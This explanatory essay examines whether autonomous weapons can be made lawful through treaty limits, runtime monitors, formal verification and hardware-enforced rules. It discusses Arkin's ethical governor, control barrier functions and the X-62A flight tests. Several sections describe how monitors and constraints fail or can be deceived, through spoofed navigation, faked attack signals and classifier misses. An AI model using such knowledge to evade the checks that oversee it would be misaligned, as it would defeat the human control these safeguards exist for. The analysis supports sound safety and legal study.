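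Older treaties set similar limits. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if the user loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if it meets several conditions. The conditions include containing fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target and able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

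The history of landmines also gives reason to doubt that limits are enough. A year after the 1996 protocol, most states decided that fences and timers did too little to protect civilians and banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC uses this to support its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a mine can remain dangerous for years while a small drone's battery may last less than an hour, but it shows that limits can seem adequate when a treaty is written and still fail in practice.

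### Programming a weapon like a soldier

Cooper shares many of these worries but reaches a more permissive conclusion. Soldiers, too, must attack only lawful targets in confusing conditions, and armies control them with target lists, rules of engagement and restrictions on who may approve a strike. She proposes programming the same controls into autonomous weapons.

She illustrates a time limit with a bridge, which may become a lawful target because enemy forces are about to cross it, while a bridge far from any fighting may not be one. A weapon's permission to attack bridges in one district could therefore lapse after a few hours.

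A limit on civilian harm is harder to program. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and Cooper accepts that a computer cannot replace a commander's judgment about this. But soldiers on the ground often lack the authority to make that judgment themselves. Their armies measure the distance from the target to the nearest person or object that is not a lawful target, and the shorter that distance, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. Cooper proposes to keep autonomous weapons out of the difficult cases by having them attack only when the expected civilian harm is zero or very low, and cancel the attack if unidentified people come within the radius of the weapon's effects.

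Cancelling an attack when the weapon detects people is a sensible rule for a machine that cannot weigh lives against military advantage, because it removes the need for that judgement. But the rule depends on the weapon's sensors. People inside a building or under trees do not appear on its camera, so the attack is not cancelled. A soldier might notice washing on a line or a bicycle at the door and wait, but the weapon would need a rule for each such clue.

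The ICRC also objects on legal grounds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself fulfil the attacker's duty to take all feasible precautions, and nor do a commander's advance instructions. The attacker must also do everything feasible to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. In addition to programming, Cooper wants everyone involved in using the weapons to have basic knowledge of how they work, and a specialist to take part in any decision to use one. She accepts that there is less scope for using them in a complex environment.

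The main disagreement is about attacks on people. Cooper thinks they could be lawful if the rules of engagement allowed the weapon to attack only someone who is unambiguously attacking its own side. The ICRC replies that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor. The ICRC's argument seems stronger, because a rule restricted to unambiguous cases works only if the weapon can recognise when a case is ambiguous.

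### False positions, old lists and moving people

Even well-chosen limits depend on information that can be wrong. An enemy can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone then compares the wrong position with the right map. If the signals place it three kilometres east of its true position, its search area moves three kilometres west. A smaller search area is safer when navigation works, but an error like this puts a larger share of it outside the intended area. A square of 25 square kilometres still overlaps the intended area by two-fifths, while a square of 5 square kilometres, about 2.2 kilometres on each side, no longer overlaps it.

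The same false position also shifts the no-strike list, so the drone avoids a field three kilometres from a hospital instead of the hospital itself, and its records show no violation. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone check its satellite position against motion sensors or pictures of the ground, and abandon the attack if they disagree. However, motion sensors become less accurate over time, and similar terrain, such as snowy fields, is hard to tell apart in pictures. The ICRC argues that spoofing, hacking and deliberate deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

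Outdated information can cause harm even without enemy action. A clinic that opened last month is missing from last year's no-strike list, and a barracks may have become a school since someone put it on the target list. Expiry dates are a good remedy for target lists, because permission to attack lapses with the entry, but they would be dangerous on a no-strike list, where protection would lapse instead. Each list therefore needs its own default for when nobody has updated it.

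People can also enter the area after launch. If a town begins to evacuate along the only road through the search area, the traffic figure that justified the attack may be wrong within minutes, as in the heavy-traffic row of the table. The weapon would still follow the area, time window and lists that the commander set. An operator watching the road could call it back if the radio link still worked.

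### Losing the link

A drone that loses contact can return to its launch point, circle while it waits for the signal, disarm its warhead or destroy itself. These responses are all fail-safe in the sense that the drone does not attack, but none is entirely safe. Returning requires reliable navigation and brings an armed drone back over friendly troops. Circling gives the operator another chance to regain contact, but the drone needs a further instruction for when its battery runs low. Disarming leaves a drone that the enemy can recover and study. Self-destruction denies the enemy the drone but sets off an explosion over anyone below.

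The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no separate clause on weapons that lose contact with their operators, so its general rule on area and time applies. If a weapon without a link cannot complete an engagement as intended, it must end the engagement because it cannot get further instructions from its operator. But the rule does not require a weapon that is still within its area and time to stop merely because the link has failed.

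Fail-safe responses make drones easier to defend against. If every drone turns back when it loses its signal, a jammer beside a tank protects the tank as effectively as a gun that shoots the drones down. Armies under heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to choose a fifth response, which is to have the drone continue the attack.

### Attacks without a link in Ukraine

This pressure is intense in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones. Even without jamming, a pilot often loses the video feed as the drone descends behind trees or buildings. One solution is to connect the drone to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Another is to add a small computer that can guide the drone through the last part of its flight.

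In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software follows it from one camera frame to the next. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the same vehicle. Under the American definitions this is still a semi-autonomous weapon, and the ICRC says that locking on to a target chosen beforehand does not in itself make a weapon autonomous. The pilot decided to attack, but once the link has failed, he or she cannot call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle.

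The best-known official claim comes from Ukraine's security service, the SBU. After its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, it said that some drones had lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads had detonated automatically at the designated targets. The SBU was describing its own success during a war, but if its account is accurate, people had chosen the targets before the link failed.

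Manufacturers make broader claims, especially that automatic guidance greatly increases the share of drones that hit. Combat videos are weak evidence for this. The pilot's video stops when the link fails, so it cannot show an attack completed afterwards. Footage from a second drone can show the hit but not whether the pilot was still steering, and wreckage can show that a drone carried a tracking computer without necessarily showing that the computer was in control. Testing a claimed hit rate would require flight logs from every drone launched, including those that missed.

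The logs would also have to record what the software does when it loses sight of the marked vehicle, for example behind smoke. If it abandons the attack, the pilot still chooses the target. If it searches for another vehicle that looks similar, the drone is selecting its own target, and the outcome depends on how large an area it may search, how long it may search, and what else is on the road.

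## Software that checks each action before it happens

A drone that loses its radio link and then loses sight of its target may start to look for another one. A second program on board, called a runtime monitor, could stop it. The monitor checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks or replaces any that break them. Limits on area, time and target type depend on such checks, because a boundary stored in a drone's memory has no effect until software compares an action with it.

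### Planner, monitor and fallback

Suppose a planner with learned components proposes that a patrol drone fly 300 metres north to inspect a vehicle. Before the command reaches the motors, the monitor reads the drone's position and speed and calculates where the command would take it. If the path stays inside the permitted area, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it blocks the command and hands control to a fallback, a simple, thoroughly tested program that might only turn the drone round. The planner gets control back once it proposes something the rules allow. The cycle repeats many times a second.

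This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the planner. The planner may be a neural network whose makers cannot explain its choices, while the monitor may be a few hundred lines of code that an engineer can read in an afternoon. But the planner must have no way to reach the motors or the warhead except through the monitor, and the monitor must act while the fallback can still help. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents that write code inside technology companies, but its finding that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late, even when no part of the system has broken, applies equally to weapons.

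### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied this idea to the decision to fire. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component between a robot's control system and its weapons that reviews every proposed use of lethal force. The US Army's research office paid for the work. The governor is named after the one on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within set limits.

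The governor holds prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition forbids force under certain conditions, such as when the target is outside the mission's boundaries. An obligation calls for force, as in "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a single mission go into a short-term store. Each rule has a logical form that software can evaluate. For example, the rule on cultural property applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

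When the control system proposes an attack, the governor turns data from the sensors and the mission map into statements of this kind. It checks that the robot's certainty about the target exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission. Then it evaluates the rules. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, each either true or false in the current situation, the test is:

permit = (not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₙ)

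A single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. Even if no prohibition applies, the robot holds fire unless at least one obligation requires the attack.

If an attack passes this test, the governor chooses a weapon and a release position. It starts with the most effective weapon, discards every position that would violate a prohibition, and picks the remaining one with the lowest estimated harm. It looks up how much harm to civilians and buildings is acceptable given the target's military importance, which is rated from 1 to 5. If the estimated harm is too great, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

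Arkin and his colleagues tried the prototype on a simulated drone whose control system proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a permitted kill zone. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike.

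This showed that a program can carry out the logic, but it showed little about how a robot would behave in a war. The weapon effects and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical, and Arkin and colleagues call accurate target identification a major assumption of their research. The result in the taxi case also depended on a number that a person had entered for the convoy's importance. That number was 2, which allows low collateral damage. At 1, the table allows none, so the governor would have rejected the same bomb and tried a smaller weapon.

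The logic also treats missing information unevenly. The robot holds fire if it lacks the information that would trigger an obligation, but if the cemetery is missing from its map, no prohibition applies and the attack can go ahead. No-strike lists have the same weakness.

Arkin intended the governor to work alongside other safeguards. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of his 2009 book, it was one of four design options, and another constrains the robot's behaviour before a proposed action reaches the governor. Communications of the ACM describes a "responsibility advisor" with an override that lets an operator stop the robot.

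### Simplex and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Arkin's governor has an easy fallback, because a robot can hold its fire and carry on with its mission. A jet diving at a mountain needs a fallback that can keep flying the aircraft. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a basic one that is simple enough to verify. A switch hands control to the basic controller before the vehicle reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The timing therefore depends on what the basic controller can do, and the switch does not need to detect whether the advanced controller has made a mistake.

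The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The Air Force fielded the system on F-16s in 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The totals probably differ because they date from different times, as an earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

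Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out from g-forces over Nevada, about six months apart. The system recovered both jets, in one case engaging at about 2,600 feet. Counting a "save" always requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a fast jet near the ground.

AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths. AFRL helped develop the system, so its estimates are not independent, but the record of saves makes a large benefit credible.

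Auto GCAS has advantages that a monitor on a weapon may lack. Software can measure height and speed well, it does not have to detect an enemy who is trying to deceive it, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. In air defence, both firing and holding fire can be dangerous. A monitor that blocked the launch would have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, but if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the battery's crew.

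### Shielding a learned controller

Shielding adapts the monitor to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Engineers write a safety rule and a simplified model of how the vehicle moves. An algorithm works out in advance every state from which the controller can keep obeying the rule indefinitely. During operation, the shield removes or replaces any action that would lead outside those states.

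A drone moving on a grid might need two squares to stop. If a forbidden square is three squares ahead, braking now stops the drone one square short of it. If the drone keeps its speed for one more square before braking, it will stop on the forbidden square. The shield therefore prevents the drone from keeping its speed when it is three squares away, even though the next square is allowed.

Engineers can also use the shield during training, so that the controller does not have to crash to learn. But a controller that has always trained behind a shield may never learn to stay away from the boundary on its own, so removing the shield later would be dangerous. A more basic difficulty is the number of states. If ten quantities describe an aircraft and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰ combinations, or 1 followed by 20 zeros, which is far too many to check one by one.

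### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid that list by using a formula. The engineer defines a number h(x) that depends on the vehicle's state x, meaning its position, speed and so on. The number is zero or more in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The monitor permits only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The rule allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at h = 0. At time t, h is therefore at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so a vehicle that starts in a safe state remains in one.

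The difficult part is choosing h. Take a vehicle that approaches a line at 50 metres a second and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

50² ÷ (2 × 5) = 250 metres

If h were simply the distance to the line, it would still equal 100 when the vehicle was 100 metres away and could no longer stop. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance from the distance d, where v is the speed:

h = d − v² ÷ (2 × 5)

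If u is the acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle brakes, then dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). The rule becomes u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). With α at 0.2 per second and a speed of 50 metres a second, it gives these limits:

| Distance to the line (m) | h (m) | What the monitor requires |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 350 | Acceleration of no more than 2 m/s² |
| 500 | 250 | No acceleration |
| 400 | 150 | Braking of at least 2 m/s² |
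| 300 | 50 | Braking of at least 4 m/s² |
| 250 | 0 | Full braking, 5 m/s² |
| 200 | −50 | Braking of 6 m/s², more than the vehicle has |

A vehicle under the monitor would have slowed before reaching the conditions in the lower rows. A larger α would let it keep its speed longer and brake harder near the end. Within these limits, most monitors of this type choose the command closest to the planner's, so they change the planner's commands only near the boundary.

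### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. They believe it was the first test of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A jet has no simple formula for stopping distance, so their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates an escape from the aircraft's current state, using a level 180-degree turn. The system sets h to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and also checks that the aircraft can complete the turn. If h is above zero, the jet can still escape.

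Guardrails does not switch abruptly between the pilot and the escape manoeuvre. It mixes their commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

The weight λ equals e^(−βh) when h is zero or more, where β is another constant that the engineer chooses. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 at the limit, where the escape manoeuvre takes over completely.

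In September 2024, during five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others the pilot rolled hard towards a geofence, a boundary on the map. The aircraft stayed within its height limits and outside the forbidden area. It exceeded the g-force limits, but only by fractions of a g, and it bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit.

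Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology, so he has an interest in a good result, but he and his colleagues report these flaws. Having a pilot try to break the limits is also a demanding test, because the method is supposed to work whatever the pilot wants.

There is less evidence for learned pilots. Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as suitable for both human and AI pilots, but a human flew every one of these tests. They also cite earlier work in which a monitor supervised a neural network that taxied an aircraft. In 2023, learned software flew the X-62A in mock dogfights for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with safety pilots on board who could take over. The Guardrails flights are encouraging for learned pilots, but the system still needs to be tested with them because learned software can change its commands faster than a human pilot can,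 and in stranger patterns.

### What a formal proof covers

Testing checks a sample of cases, while formal verification proves mathematically that a design or program meets a written specification in every case that a model allows. For the braking vehicle, a proof would show that it never crosses the line if it starts with h at zero or more, its brakes deliver 5 m/s², and the monitor knows its distance and speed and acts without delay.

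If the monitor applies full braking at 250 metres but the brakes are wet and deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 312.5 metres to stop and crosses the line at about 22 metres a second. If the brakes work but the monitor reacts half a second late, the vehicle stops 25 metres beyond the line. If the navigation system places the vehicle 30 metres further from the line than it is, it stops 30 metres beyond. In each case the proof is valid, but one of its assumptions, about the brakes, the monitor's reaction time or the navigation, is false.

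The g-force overshoots on the X-62A had this kind of cause. Guardrails used a model that treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, and assumes that the g-force follows the pilot's command with a simple lag. In the model, capping the command at 4 g keeps the aircraft at or below 4 g, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way and went slightly over. Singletary and colleagues suggest a safety margin or a more detailed model of the response. A margin is usually easier, but it also forbids some safe manoeuvres.

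A proof about a design may not cover the code that implements it. The clock error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran came from the computer's arithmetic, not from the method of predicting a Scud's position. A proof that included the arithmetic could have exposed the error if it covered 100 hours of continuous running. Designers who expected runs of a few hours might well have proved the software correct for eight hours and missed the failure.

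### Vehicles the monitor cannot recognise

Position, speed and height are physical quantities, and engineers can usually say how large the measurement errors are. But "protected vehicle" is a label from a classifier, so a proof that a weapon never attacks anything its classifier labels an ambulance does not cover the ambulances the classifier misses.

Suppose the classifier misses 2 per cent of protected vehicles, and the weapon encounters 500 of them during a campaign:

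500 × 0.02 = 10

On average, the monitor cannot protect ten of them, even though its logic is always correct. The weapon will not necessarily attack all ten, because the planner also has to propose each attack. But the planner often uses the same classifier. When that classifier mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher, the planner proposes an attack and the monitor allows it.

A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first one's, both would miss only 0.04 per cent of vehicles, or an average of 0.2 out of 500. But independence is hard to achieve, because two classifiers trained on similar pictures may both fail to recognise an ambulance covered in mud. If the second catches only half of the vehicles that the first misses, five of the 500 remain unprotected.

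Designers can also make the classifier label a vehicle as protected on weaker evidence. The classifier then misses fewer protected vehicles but also labels more real launchers as protected, and an army under attack will accept only a limited number of those errors.

To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers must run the software on about 3,000 protected vehicles without a single miss. The result applies only if the test vehicles resemble those on the battlefield, and an enemy who learns which vehicles the weapon spares has a reason to disguise launchers as them.

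### Weapons that cannot attack first

Some proposals would use such checks to restrain a whole state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is "active shields", an idea they take from a 1987 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. These weapons have built-in constraints on attack, and the strictest version can fire only in response to an enemy's aggression.

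Patell and Guest set three conditions. Rivals must be able to confirm that the weapons have the constraint, the weapons must make up a large enough share of the arsenal, and they must be hard for both the owner and the enemy to deceive. An owner who wanted to attack first could feed the weapon false evidence of an enemy attack, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep the weapon locked. Jamming a signal may be easier than forging one that carries a cryptographic signature, but with radar or seismic sensors, faking an attack may be easier than hiding one completely. States would also have a reason to press for unlocking conditions that they secretly knew how to fake.

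A geofence would be a simpler constraint, because it is much easier for a weapon to determine where it is than whether a war has begun. Patell and Guest give the example of a nuclear missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But that missile also could not retaliate, which is its main purpose. If an enemy attack lifts the geofence, the weapon again has to detect an attack. Geofences suit interceptors better, because interceptors can do their job over their owner's territory.

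Patell and Guest call active shields speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a limit today. They add that even an imperfect constraint could reassure a rival if it made a first strike likely to fail and a defensive strike likely to succeed. This seems right for purely defensive weapons. But for missiles that can reach an enemy's cities, the constraint is only as reliable as its attack detector, and a false alarm would unlock the missiles when their owner's leaders were most afraid.

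### Legal rules enforced in hardware

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting legal and military rules on a separate chip inside the machine. An officer drafts a mission plan in the usual format and pairs paragraphs of it with exact rules. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. Before the machine acts, the chip allows the act, denies it or refers it to a named commander. Several designated officers would each have to approve some kinds of engagement, which makes the check an authorisation step. Whether software can express the laws of war in this form is a separate problem.

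One worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four rules run on its chip and block any manoeuvre outside the plan, with or without a radio link. Two more run on a remote system, which checks the drone's records after it reconnects. The drone's authority expires at limits set in the plan, but without a link it cannot receive an order to stop. It also cannot refer doubtful cases to a commander, so the officer who writes the plan has to decide beforehand whether the drone should act or refrain in those cases.

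If the designers leave no route around a separate chip, a faulty planner cannot skip or rewrite the chip's rules. The records would help investigators establish who approved an attack, under which orders and on what data. Blycha and colleagues also want the system to detect when someone has retrained a model since its legal review, which addresses a serious weakness of learned components.

The proposal is still far from a working weapon. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they list a formal specification, an analysis of possible attackers and empirical validation among the open questions. The chip also would not solve the problem of the ten unprotected vehicles. It would reject sensor data that fails a check of its digest, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. A matching digest shows that the picture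 has not changed since the software computed the code, but not that the classifier has labelled it correctly.

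## Which laws of war can be written as instructions

A chip can block unlawful attacks only if someone has first turned the law into conditions that software can evaluate. The laws of war place three main duties on an attacker, all set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take steps to check the target, reduce harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the facts change.

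### Distinction

An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, so software that reliably recognises tanks can establish that condition, leaving only the second to be assessed.

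A bridge is harder because, as in Cooper's example, it may be a lawful target for only a few hours. It looks the same on camera whether an enemy battalion is driving towards it, has already crossed, or can use a ford nearby. A programmer could write a test such as "enemy vehicles within two kilometres and approaching", but the ICRC points out that judging an object's purpose means working out what the enemy intends. A battalion that meets the test may be about to turn off before the river.

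Intention matters even more with people. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A farmer with a rifle on a hillside may be guarding his goats or keeping watch for a militia. The ICRC gives the similar case of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he wants to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain.

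The law has a default for doubtful cases, which is to presume that the person is a civilian. Software can copy this by holding fire at anyone it cannot classify, but somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough. Suppose that 1,000 men in a valley carry rifles and 20 of them are fighters, and that the software labels 95 per cent of each group correctly:

20 × 0.95 = 19 fighters labelled as fighters

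980 × 0.05 = 49 farmers labelled as fighters

Of the 68 men labelled "fighter", 72 per cent are farmers. A soldier at a checkpoint also makes mistakes, but he can ask a man why he has a rifle.

The law protects soldiers as soon as they surrender, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or stagger towards the enemy for help. A programmer can forbid a weapon to fire at anyone who raises their hands, drops their rifle or shows a white cloth. That rule would save some lives, but no list of signs covers everyone the law protects. The ICRC warns that using large numbers of autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could break the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

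### Proportionality and the casualty threshold

Part of the proportionality test is arithmetic. To estimate collateral damage, a planner lists the buildings in the area a weapon would affect and estimates how many civilians are in each at a given hour. The planner then multiplies each number by the share of people the weapon would probably kill or injure.

In an invented example, an ammunition store stands near a house and a workshop. The house has six people in it at night and two by day, and the workshop has 30 by day and none at night. A large bomb would harm half the people in the house and a fifth of those in the workshop. A small bomb would harm a tenth and a fiftieth. For the large bomb by day, the estimate is:

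2 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.2 = 7

| Bomb | Time | Expected civilian casualties | With a limit of 5 | With a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Day | 7 | Refer to a senior officer | Refer |
| Large | Night | 3 | Permit | Refer |
| Small | Day | 0.8 | Permit | Permit |
| Small | Night | 0.6 | Permit | Permit |

A computer can estimate a strike's civilian deaths faster than a planner can, and the estimate is as accurate as the headcounts and weapon tests behind it. But no measurement of bombs or buildings can show whether the limit on expected deaths should be five or one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government required air commanders to get the Secretary of Defense's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. It chose that threshold and could have set it at three instead.

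A fixed limit also differs from the legal test, which compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. With a limit of five, the software would permit three civilian casualties to destroy one lorry full of tents, which is probably excessive. It would refer to a person a strike with seven expected casualties on a battery that is shelling a city, though that strike might well be lawful. Arkin's ethical governor adjusts the limit to the target's importance, which a person has to enter.

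A target's importance is hard to enter in advance because it depends on the rest of the war. Suppose the battalion is now crossing the bridge, with 200 refugees walking among the vehicles. If the troops are about to surround a town, stopping them offers a large advantage. If they lose their fuel depot an hour later and cannot go much further, the advantage shrinks, although the scene on the bridge has not changed. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as a hospital losing its water because the main runs across the bridge.

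A commander also has to specify which strikes count as one attack, because the software cannot determine this from the targets alone. Twenty strikes with the small bomb at night, each on a similar store with a similar house nearby, would be expected to cause 12 casualties. Each strike is within a limit of one, but the total exceeds a limit of five. The ICRC accepts that when munitions attack the radars of a single air-defence system, the attacker may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, but unrelated strikes need separate judgements.

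### Precautions

Computers are well suited to several precautions. Arkin's governor selects the weapon release position with the lowest estimated harm. Software can also keep checking the target area and cancel an attack faster than a person could.

The duty to take precautions is hard to write as an instruction because the law requires only "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. At the bridge, waiting for a gap in the line of refugees might save most of them, but the battalion could be across by then. The law also requires an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit one, but a warning would alert the troops as well as help the refugees leave. If the software's only instruction were to minimise civilian harm, it would never attack, so someone has to decide how much military advantage to give up for each reduction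 in risk to civilians.

Jensen (2020), an American law professor, goes through these duties clause by clause in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He thinks none of them rules out autonomous weapons, but he accepts that one clause inherently calls for judgement. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Software can rank the danger, but whether two targets offer a "similar" advantage depends on the commander's plan.

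The ICRC argues that, as a precaution, the law may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person step in and prevent civilian harm instead of an autonomous one, if that is feasible. The attacker makes this choice before launch, so it cannot be written into the autonomous weapon's code.

### The argument for coding the law

The case for coding the law starts from how badly people behave in war. Arkin, in *Counterpoint*, calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) cites findings by the US Army Medical Command that troops who were stressed, angry or mourning colleagues were more likely to report having mistreated civilians. These findings are good evidence that strain and abuse are linked, but weaker evidence about targeting, because mistreating a civilian is different from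 mistaking one for a fighter.

Arkin's next premise is that machines lack these weaknesses. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous robotic weapons could reduce civilian casualties* lists his reasons. A robot can take risks to protect civilians, has no anger to cloud its judgement, and can combine more information in less time. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their violations, which might deter some violations. The point about risk is persuasive, because a robot at a checkpoint can let a speeding car come closer before anyone has to decide whether it is an attack. But a remote-controlled robot has the same advantage and leaves the decision to a person. Anger can also still affect how a robot is used, since an angry commander can set a high casualty limit for it.

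The third premise is that programmers can write the rules down. A computer can follow any procedure that someone can specify in enough detail, but the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that there is no adequate definition of a civilian to translate into code. He also doubts that the sensors are good enough, noting that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

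A learned classifier may still face the first problem, even though it needs labelled examples instead of a definition. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who argues that training labels must be precise, while the law may be vague by design so that commanders can use their judgement and others can challenge it later. If two lawyers disagree about whether the farmer on the hillside is a lookout, the label records only the opinion of the one the developers asked.

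Arkin's answer is to narrow the task. He recommends such weapons only for missions with what he calls "bounded morality", such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone in Korea, and for high-intensity wars between states. Guarding the demilitarised zone avoids most of the difficulty because the land is empty. Clearing rooms seems a poor example, because families live in houses and a cornered soldier may surrender at any moment.

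### Does the law require a human decision?

The last premise is legal. Jensen argues that the law requires certain results and a certain analysis, but does not require a human to do the analysis at each strike. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible", whether by a person or a machine. He quotes Paul Ney, then the US Department of Defense's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be useful but should not be "an end in itself". He also borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target through cloud, relying on intelligence, legal review and coordinates from others. Air forces routinely carry out such strikes, even though the pilot has neither seen the target nor analysed the law.

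The ICRC replies that the treaty places these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Jensen agrees that people are responsible, including the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle and those who develop, review and approve it. But Jensen and the ICRC disagree about whether those people can leave part of the legal assessment to a machine after launch. The ICRC thinks they cannot, and bases its proposed limits on that view. Among states, Greece and Germany support the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while the United States does not.

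The philosopher Peter Asaro raises an objection that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. He holds that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, and that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes". Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, quote this argument but respond that people also wrote the weapon's program and chose to deploy it, so it is unclear what makes a soldier's decision on the battlefield morally different from theirs.

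*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who want controls on military robots, explains that the group's call for a human decision was a new principle and did not claim to be provable from existing law. Jensen therefore seems right that current law contains no explicit rule requiring human judgement at each strike. But his conclusion depends on an autonomous weapon being able to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and he leaves open whether any machine can.

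### Restraint beyond the law

Shany and Shereshevsky, law professors in Israel, accept for the sake of argument that machines could follow the law better than soldiers do. They still see a loss if a weapon is programmed to attack every lawful target, because the laws of war permit such attacks but never oblige a soldier to make them.

Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". The soldier was still a lawful target, because no rule of war protects a soldier for being half-dressed.

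Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, replies that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed mercy must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. That comparison is hard to make with numbers, because a soldier who decides not to fire usually leaves no record. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument depends on someone still being able to choose, even on a whim, rather than on compassion. That choice gives the person being targeted some hope of a different outcome.

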